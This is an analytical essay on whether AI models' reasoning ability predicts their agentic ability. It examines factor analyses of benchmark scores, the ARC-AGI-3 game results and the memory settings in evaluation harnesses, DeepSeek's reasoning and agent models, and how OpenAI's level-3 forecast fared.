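Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Two of the benchmarks test agents: Terminal-Bench, where a model completes tasks using a computer's command line, and τ-Bench, where it uses tools while dealing with a user.

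| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Doctorate-level science questions | 0.943 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent tasks on a command line | 0.834 |
| τ-Bench | Agent tasks with a user and tools | 0.818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard exam questions | 0.768 |

The two agent tests have higher loadings than Humanity's Last Exam, which requires no action. This table would be hard to explain if reasoning and agency were unrelated.

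The link between reasoning and agentic scores is still loose enough to matter for a forecast. If one factor explains the scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For GPQA Diamond, a science test, and Terminal-Bench, an agentic test, that is 0.943 × 0.834, or about 0.79. At that correlation, knowing a model's science score reduces the typical error in predicting its agentic score by a little under 40 per cent, to √(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.61 of what it would otherwise be.

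Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models some tests from clinical psychology. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain any. The player has to keep track of the state of the task, as agents do. On the harder version with pictures, several models scored close to zero and GPT-5 scored 0.63, even though the models could see the full record of their earlier moves. People given the same record scored 0.96. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score to 0.99, so its main problem seems to have been using the picture rather than planning the search.

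Scores on another of the tests, a set of visual puzzles, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A general factor covers only the tests used to derive it, and a different set could produce a weaker one.

### The effect of release dates

Almost everything about AI models has improved over the past few years, so two unrelated abilities would correlate strongly in any table that mixes old and new models. Suppose six models have these scores:

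| Model | Released | Reasoning test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 70 |
| F | 2025 | 75 | 75 |

Among the 2023 models, agentic scores fall as reasoning scores rise, with a correlation of exactly −1. The same is true of the 2025 models. But across all six models, both scores average 50 and the correlation is 3,650 ÷ 3,850, or about 0.95. The first component accounts for (1 + 0.95) ÷ 2, or about 97 per cent, of the variance, and looks like an extremely strong general factor.

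Subtracting each year's average from the scores leaves Models A and D each with −5 and +5, B and E each with +5 and −5, and C and F with zeros. The first component accounts for all of the remaining variance, but its two weights have opposite signs, so it now measures how far a model favours one skill over the other.

Real scores are less extreme. Krakauer examined 19 models on five tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond. Release date alone explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each test. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. So for these tests, release dates inflate the general factor but don't fully explain it.

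Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed scores on 19 kinds of language and logic puzzle. Larger models tend to do better on nearly all of them. The average correlation between the puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of the scores that size could predict. Models that did well on one kind of puzzle still had a moderate tendency to do well on the others.

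Neither of these corrections covered agent tests, and the analysis of 156 models, which did include agent tests, didn't correct for release date. The correlation of 0.79 between science questions and command-line tasks is therefore probably too high, but we can't tell from these studies by how much. The problem is especially serious for METR's time horizon. Epoch AI points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart would rank in much the same order on almost any test.

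Removing the trend can also understate the link between reasoning and agentic scores. If better reasoning produces better agents, and reasoning improved steadily from year to year, part of that effect would look like a trend and the correction would remove it. The true strength of the link is probably between the raw and corrected figures.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

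Krakauer also repeated the analysis within separate periods, using four of his tests (all but GPQA Diamond). Each period covers only a few months, so this mostly avoids the problem of mixing old and new models.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

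The last period begins with o1, and Krakauer suggests that reasoning models added a second dimension. On his account, these models excel at problems that reward a long search for the answer, while other models still do well on tests of broad knowledge. If that is right, it counts against a single ability behind all the scores, because developers improved one kind of problem-solving more than others.

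The evidence for the last step is very thin, since it comes from only four models and Krakauer says he can't test the result statistically. The 64 per cent figure means little here. Shuffling removed every real relationship from his tables of seven models and four tests, yet one shuffled table in twenty had a first component with at least that share. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models.

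The tests had also become too easy. Krakauer treats a test as no longer able to separate models once scores pass 90 per cent, and by late 2024 the best models were near or above that on several of these tests. When scores are bunched at the top, small chance differences determine the order, and correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely related as before. The drop from 92 to 80 per cent also came before the table included any reasoning models, so those models can't be the whole explanation.

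He also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs, so that models gain in one skill partly at the expense of another. This would matter a lot if it were true. His evidence is that after he subtracted the general factor from the five-test table, seven of the ten correlations between what remained were negative, with an average of −0.24.

But the arithmetic nearly guarantees that average. The subtraction removes each model's total, so when the weights are almost equal, as they were here, the model's leftovers must add up to about zero across the tests. A model with a surplus on one test must have a deficit on others. If the leftovers vary by about the same amount on each of *K* tests, their average correlation must be about −1 ÷ (*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. We would therefore expect Krakauer's average whether or not trade-offs exist. The individual pairs are more informative.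 Leftovers on MATH rose and fell with those on GPQA Diamond, and leftovers on GSM8K with those on HumanEval.

### "Claudiness", and two explanations of the general factor

Epoch looked for a second component in its own, much larger collection of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights spread fairly evenly across tests of science, mathematics and coding. The second was only on the borderline of statistical significance, but it separated agent tests from hard mathematics:

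| Test | What it involves | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual puzzles | −0.28 |
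| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

This component is called "Claudiness" because a colleague recognised that the pattern described Anthropic's models. The five highest scores all belonged to versions of Claude, and the five lowest to OpenAI's models, including GPT-5 and the reasoning model o4-mini.

The second component describes how a model differs from others of the same general capability. A Claude model of that period typically did better on agent tasks than its overall level would suggest, and worse on very hard mathematics. The negative weights don't mean that good agents are bad at mathematics. Some weights had to be negative because the second component must be unrelated to the first, whose weights are all positive. But the agent tests ended up together on one side and the hardest mathematics on the other, which the method didn't require.

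Epoch also filled in missing scores by averaging the scores of the five most similar models. This assumes that models that score similarly on some tests also score similarly on others, so it may have made the general factor look a little stronger than it is.

Epoch offers two explanations of why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but the scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers do all of that work. The scores would look roughly the same in either world.

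Suppose a laboratory spends a year improving only its model's mathematics. In the deep world, the model should also become a better agent, so a record mathematics score would be a reason to expect better agents. In the contingent world, the score would show only that the laboratory had invested in mathematics.

Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to pay for it if one kind of training improved everything. This isn't decisive either, because the specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks. Altman's remark was about inferring agency from reasoning, while Claudiness mainly concerns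 inferring mathematical ability from agency. The low Claudiness scores of GPT-5 and o4-mini are more direct evidence about Altman's inference, because both were strong reasoners that did worse on agent tasks than their general level would predict.

### Four skills, with people on the same scales

Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but are close to guessing on doctorate-level science questions, and many models show the reverse. A single index can't represent both patterns, so in September 2026 a group of researchers rebuilt Epoch's index with four skills instead of one and placed nine levels of human ability, from an average person to committees of experts, on the same scales.

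They used a method from educational testing. If θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>4</sub> are a test-taker's four skills, the expected score on a benchmark is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>θ<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>θ<sub>4</sub> − *d*).

Here *c* is the score from guessing, the *a*'s measure how much the benchmark depends on each skill, *d* is its difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The researchers chose a name for each skill after seeing which benchmarks depended on it most.

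| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Around a skilled generalist, below the experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | Around a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | Easy tests from before 2024 | Unknown, as no recent model has taken the tests that define it |

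The science scale mostly rewards broad recall, so the gap between the science and agentic rows is not direct evidence that reasoning can be far more advanced than agency. A skilled generalist gets 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Even people with doctorates in the subject get only 43 per cent on the chemistry questions, where the best model gets 81 per cent. Every model on this scale since 2023 scores above all the human levels, yet nobody thinks the 2023 models reasoned better than expert committees.

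The abstract puzzles are closer to what this report has so far meant by human-level reasoning, because they supply everything needed for the answer. On the scale for those puzzles, the best AI systems had reached about the same human level as on the agentic scale. The four-skill model therefore offers less support for a gap between reasoning and agency than its most striking result suggests. It also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the systems' positions on these scales may already be out of date.

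These positions are uncertain for other reasons. Only 6 per cent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills, and the researchers had to add two assumptions to make them agree. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and they favoured estimates in which each new release in a family of models was better than the last. The first assumption is especially questionable for agency, because a professor of chemistry may be no better than a capable office manager at completing a long task.

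Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human levels differently from the other six, most of all on the agentic scale. Those four placed people much lower, with the best models about to pass every human level, including the committees. In the other six runs, the best models pass them all in mid-2027. The human figures for agentic work come from only a few measurements, so the data can't show which runs are right.

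The researchers also looked at whether strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. They assume it does in their formula, which adds the skills before comparing the total with the difficulty. In the alternative, a benchmark has a separate hurdle for each skill, and the expected score is the product of the chances of clearing each one. Suppose a task draws equally on reasoning and agentic skill, guessing never works, the total difficulty is 4, and each hurdle has a difficulty of 2.

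| System | Reasoning | Agentic skill | Score if skills add up | Score if each is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant reasoner, weak agent | 6 | −2 | 50% | 2% |
| All-rounder | 2 | 2 | 50% | 25% |

If strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, a system that reasons well enough can succeed at agent tasks. If agent tasks require every skill, a system that reasons brilliantly but can't keep track of a project will nearly always fail, and better reasoning will hardly help. DeepMind's hypothesis that one serious weakness leaves a system unable to do some things is closer to the second possibility.

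The researchers could not get a stable fit for the version with separate hurdles. A version that mixed hurdles with adding worked only under heavy restrictions and made worse predictions. This is slight evidence that skills add together, but a complicated formula may also fail because there are too few scores to fit it. They also had only overall benchmark scores, and an average over hundreds of tasks can hide the individual tasks that a model failed because it lacked a single skill.

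### What a general factor leaves open

Even a perfectly measured general factor would allow many exceptions. If the correlation of 0.79 is accurate and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about one in five models with above-average reasoning would still be below average as agents, which could not happen if good reasoning guaranteed good agency.

A correlation also doesn't measure how good the agents are. In the table of six invented models, dividing every agent score by ten leaves the correlation at 0.95, although the best agent then scores 8 instead of 80. A strong general factor implies that a model that reasons better than its rivals is likely to be a better agent too, but this could be true even if none of them can be trusted with a week's work. Someone who wants to know when agents will reach OpenAI's level 3 needs the actual scores as well as the correlation.

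A correlation between reasoning and agentic scores is also symmetric, so it can't show which ability implies the other. The tables leave out driverless taxis and protein predictors because these systems can't take the tests, which gives the tables the same bias as a Guttman table of language models alone.

The deep and contingent explanations predict different results when a developer improves only one ability. Models that could reason very well before anyone had put much effort into making them act are a better test of this than a table of finished models, because most developers have worked on reasoning and agency at the same time.

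## Strong reasoners that were weak agents, and what closed the gap

In March 2026 the best AI models could solve most of a set of abstract puzzles but made almost no progress in a set of simple games. The ARC Prize Foundation built both tests from coloured grids, and neither requires language or specialist knowledge. The main difference is that players have to explore the games to find out how they work. This is probably the clearest case of good reasoning without agency, and the leading models closed the gap in less than six months.

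### Puzzles that supply everything, and games that don't

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For instance, the rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the smallest object inside it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about five minutes per puzzle on average, and the foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. ARC Prize gives a model the puzzle and takes back a grid, with no tools or harness. The puzzle contains all the information the solver needs, so the test fits the narrow sense of human-level reasoning.

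Solving one of these puzzles can still involve something like trial and error. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the "refinement loop" as the main theme of the 2025 competition. A system using this method writes a program for one puzzle and improves it repeatedly. But it can check each version against the examples supplied with the puzzle, so it never has to look for evidence.

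An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on cells. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough for players to learn the controls, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. A player who suspects that pushing a red block opens a gate has to push the block to find out, just as the engineer with the broken cable had to test a joint.

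The scoring is harsh. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* moves and the system takes *a* moves, the system's score for that level is

(*h* ÷ *a*)².

A system that takes 40 moves where a person takes 20 scores 25 per cent. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first. ARC Prize also stops a system once it has used five times as many moves as a typical person.

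A system that finished every level of every game but always took three times as many moves as a person would score 11 per cent. One that played the first two of five levels perfectly and then got stuck would score 20 per cent, because those levels carry 3 of the 15 units of weight. A score of 8 per cent therefore does not mean that a system solved 8 per cent of the games.

The 100 per cent figure for humans means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored only 48 per cent on the public games.

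### High scores on one test and tiny scores on the other

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games. The best score at launch was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent, although it had solved about 77 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles a month earlier. Another Google system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had solved about 85 per cent of those puzzles.

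ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores on both tests.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
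| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Grok 4.7 solved far fewer puzzles than GPT-5.6 but did slightly better in the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Skill at static puzzles therefore does not guarantee skill at exploring. Inkling 2 Small still had this mismatch in November 2026, when several companies' best models were close to perfect on the games.

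Some of the scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it replies. This makes little difference for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives it 88.3 per cent on the puzzles at the same effort that produced 30.16 per cent on the games. Differences in harness could matter more, and the results table doesn't show which harness produced each score.

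The puzzle scores are also open to doubt because ARC Prize believes that the leading models have seen many similar puzzles in training, whether or not their developers intended this. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model wrote about "green" and "magenta" squares, using the colour ARC uses for each number. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model attempt them, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked.

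A model prepared this way may be worse at unfamiliar problems than its 92.5 per cent suggests. In that case, part of the gap came from one test being more familiar than the other, and had little to do with the difference between reasoning and acting. I doubt this explains the whole gap, because the same models were also very good at mathematics and science questions, but it makes the separation between the two abilities less clear than it appears from the scores alone.

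### Two settings that let a model remember

ARC Prize first attributed the low scores to poor understanding. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its researchers replayed the games of two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training, and sometimes beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

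OpenAI proposed a simpler cause for at least some of this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). Its staff had puzzled over the 7.8 per cent, and they found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Suppose the model worked out on move 12 that the gate opens only when both blocks touch the wall. On move 13 it could still see that it had pressed "left", perhaps with a short note, but its reasoning was gone and it had to work out the game again.

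The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. A person needs about 50 moves for one of the longer levels in the public games. A model playing as well as a person would therefore lose the start of that level before finishing it.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private thoughts in the record, and *compaction* replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

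The tripling applies only to the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private games. There is no obvious way to convert one score into the other, because ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its paper and as harder in its later testing policy.

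The next model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave a better comparison because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses on the same semi-private games. The *standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward whatever notes the model saves. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

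| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra performed almost perfectly at every effort setting. At maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of game levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

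TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the top row, since 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort beats 62.7 per cent with the maximum. The games may still require reasoning, because the setting only limits how much the model thinks privately before a reply. The model keeps everything it learned in training and can still work things out in its visible notes.

That may also be why "none" beat "low" on the standard harness. The harness keeps the model's visible notes for the next move but deletes its private thinking. A little private thinking could then be worse than none, because the model loses useful reasoning it would otherwise have written in its notes. This is only a guess, and with a single run at each setting, the surprising result could also be due to chance.

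The top row is also a slight problem for OpenAI's explanation, because retaining private reasoning should help little when the model does none. The jump from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent presumably came mostly from compaction and a fuller record of the game.

### Did the harness restore an ability or supply one?

These results may mean that the models could already play the games and lacked only a memory. Or keeping track of a task may itself be a large part of being an agent, in which case software that does this for the model supplies some of the ability. ARC Prize leans towards the second view. It wants the model to decide what to write down, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

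Some of the improvement from added software may come from knowledge of the task built into it. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game, TR87. On a game called BP35, it scored 0 with and without the harness. The researchers' strategies evidently suited some games and not others, so the model should not get all the credit for the 97.1 per cent.

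Retained reasoning and compaction differ from harnesses built for the test because they contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3 and work the same way when a model is debugging a website. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, made roughly the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that companies report them along with the cost.

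By this standard, the two settings mostly restored an ability. Deleting a model's thoughts after each move is like rubbing out each line of working during a long division test, which would make even someone who can divide fail.

But memory was only part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3 per cent with both settings on. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, without the adapter, where its predecessor had scored 7.8. Astra seems to have been much better at taking notes. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted, and which moves to make in which order. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely.

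Given a place to run code, Astra also built some of its own harness. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to navigate, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This makes it harder to say who supplied the ability, since people provided the place to run code but the model wrote everything specific to the game.

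Other companies also got large gains from software. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same result with a general-purpose harness, although the company is advertising its own product. If these claims are right, models that looked like mediocre agents in July needed only better software to become excellent ones, at least in small games.

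This is good evidence that strong reasoning is enough for an agent once a few easily built additions are made, with two qualifications. Nobody fixed the list of additions in advance, so we are counting the ones that worked. And an agent that takes little work to build can still be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

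The games are also much simpler than most work. They have fixed rules, a definite end and no other people, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes. ARC Prize itself points out these limits and doesn't regard Astra as AGI.

### Practice on similar games

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Part of the improvement may have come from training aimed at the kind of game the benchmark uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The company could have collected examples of people exploring and recovering from mistakes in similar games, then rewarded the model for doing the same. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and ARC Prize attributes it to stronger logical reasoning.

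Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement there. Opus 5 roughly tied with two other models. On a puzzle with familiar rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On one that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

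ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward from one move to the next. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost, so the March scores come from a slightly harder version of the test.

If practice on similar games explains much of the rise, the models' new skill may not extend far beyond such games. Developers would also have closed the gap by training agents, rather than by simply giving reasoners a memory.

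### What training on mathematics does for tool use

The most direct way to separate these possibilities is to train a model only to reason and see whether it becomes a better agent. Maggie Huan and colleagues did nearly this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first tested more than 20 open models on mathematics, science questions, coding, agent planning and instruction following. Most models that excelled at mathematics had not carried those gains over to other fields.

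They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, it often lost general abilities, whereas the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, carried over well to other fields. Reinforcement learning is also the method Aschenbrenner expected to turn chatbots into agents. However, answering questions about plans is very different from carrying one out.

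The Chinese company DeepSeek unintentionally provided a test with real tool use. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was worse at calling tools and at long exchanges than V3, its ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. That August it published scores for updated versions of R1 and V3, and for V3.1, a newer model it had trained further for agent work.

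| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, updated | 59.4% | 45.4% | 13.3% |
| R1, updated | 91.4% | 44.6% | 5.7% |
| V3.1, without extended thinking | 66.3% | 66.0% | 31.3% |

R1 scored 32 points higher than V3 at mathematics, but it was no better at fixing software and less than half as good on the command line. V3.1 in its quick mode was far behind R1 at mathematics but was by far the best agent of the three. These are the company's own figures, and V3.1 had received more general training as well as agent training, so we can't attribute the entire gain to agent training. But the comparison between R1 and V3 is hard to reconcile with the idea that better reasoning is enough to make a better agent.

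The extra training need not be large. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, first trained its Kimi-Dev model to repair software by a fixed procedure of finding the right file and editing it. The model solved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified that way. The researchers then trained it on 5,000 recorded attempts by agents that chose their own steps, which is very few by the standards of the field. Working as an agent, Kimi-Dev solved 48.6 per cent, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 12 points below its own score with the fixed procedure. The model could already repair software, and it needed comparatively little training to do so as an agent.

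Companies now do this kind of training routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's progress in office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". The same page reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved nearly the same share of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 89.2 and 90.0 per cent, but scored 17.4 and 31.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. The puzzle scores had little room left to rise, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's.

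### Memory as a separate ability

The ARC-AGI-3 results are consistent with *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors published in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and 7 for reasoning about new problems, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them later.

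A model can score zero there and still play a 20-minute game well. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers make up for the missing memory by giving models a very large working space. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they can make a system look more general than it is. Compaction is another such workaround, since it lets a model finish a game that it won't remember the next day.

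The workarounds are improving. OpenAI has given Astra an experimental feature in Codex, its coding product, that lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job, including details that a summary would have dropped. This helps with projects that last days, but it may not answer Patel's complaint, because searching old notes is not the same as getting better with practice.

People with frontal lobe damage show a similar split between reasoning and acting. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR. After surgeons removed a tumour, he still had a very high IQ and could discuss moral and financial problems sensibly, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess gave three patients with frontal damage some simple rules and a list of errands to run in a shopping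 street, such as buying a loaf and finding out a few facts. The patients did well on intelligence tests, but they organised the errands badly and broke the rules more often than healthy people did. These are only a few cases, and an AI model isn't built like a brain. But they show that people, too, can do well on self-contained problems and still struggle to carry out everyday tasks.

### Work on a real computer

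OSWorld 2.0 is closer to errands than any game. It tests whether a model can complete tasks by operating ordinary computer programs. OpenAI gives these scores for a version that works without the internet:

| Model | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Approximate time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 75 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 40 minutes |

A partial score gives credit for unfinished work, so the share of tasks each model completed is presumably lower. The times come from simulations of how quickly the model would respond. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and TNW reports that the company changed several other figures on the page after the launch, so small differences in its tables deserve little weight.

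Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.2 and 7.8 per cent on the ARC games in July, but they are less than five points apart here. This suggests that the standard harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look like a much worse agent than it was. Astra improved greatly on the games but gained just seven points on office software, which suggests that near-perfect play in small games is only loosely related to success on a messy desktop.

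Astra's abilities are still uneven. OpenAI reports that it solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks. The tests measure different things, so the 56-point gap doesn't show how far its agency trails its reasoning. But few people who can do research mathematics would fail more than half of a set of office tasks because they couldn't use the software.

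### Was Altman right?

In September 2024 Altman said that level 2 (reasoners) would enable level 3 (agents) "relatively quickly". OpenAI's one-line definition of an agent is a system that can take actions, and ReAct's loop had already met that definition in 2022. OpenAI released its first widely publicised agent, a web-browsing system called Operator, in January 2025, four months after the preview of o1.

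The longer description in Bloomberg's report, several days of action on a user's behalf, is a better test. Anthropic claimed in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported that a group of its agents had worked on a web browser for about a week and written over a million lines of code. Judged by how long they kept going, agents reached several days in software development 12 to 16 months after Altman spoke. I think that counts as "relatively quickly".

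Both claims came from companies with a commercial interest in making them, and they are about how long the agents ran, not how good the work was. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still needed help with most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. I know of no evidence that by November 2026 any agent could dependably handle an ordinary user's general affairs, such as sorting out a house move over several days.

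Altman's prediction was roughly right about programming, but more than two years later it had not yet come true for everyday work. Even in programming, strong reasoners needed memory, tools and another round of training before they could keep working on a task for days.

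## Agents without expertise, and inventions without autonomy

If OpenAI's levels are nested, every agent must also be a good reasoner, and every innovator must also be an agent. Whether a system is an exception to either rule depends on how much it must be able to do to count as an agent or an innovator.

### A game player that only keeps a map

When ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, the leading language models scored 0 per cent. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe a player that did much better with no language model and no training. The preview had six games with 52 levels in total. Their player works like this:

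1. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour.
2. It finds anything that looks like a status bar and ignores it. The bar counts down the remaining moves, so otherwise every screen would look new.
3. It converts the rest of the picture into a short code, which lets it recognise a screen it has seen before.
4. It adds the screen to a map. Each point on the map is a screen, and each arrow is an action that led from one screen to another.
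5. It tries an action it hasn't yet tried on this screen. In games that involve clicking, it sorts the patches into five groups by size, shape and colour, and starts with the ones that look most like buttons.
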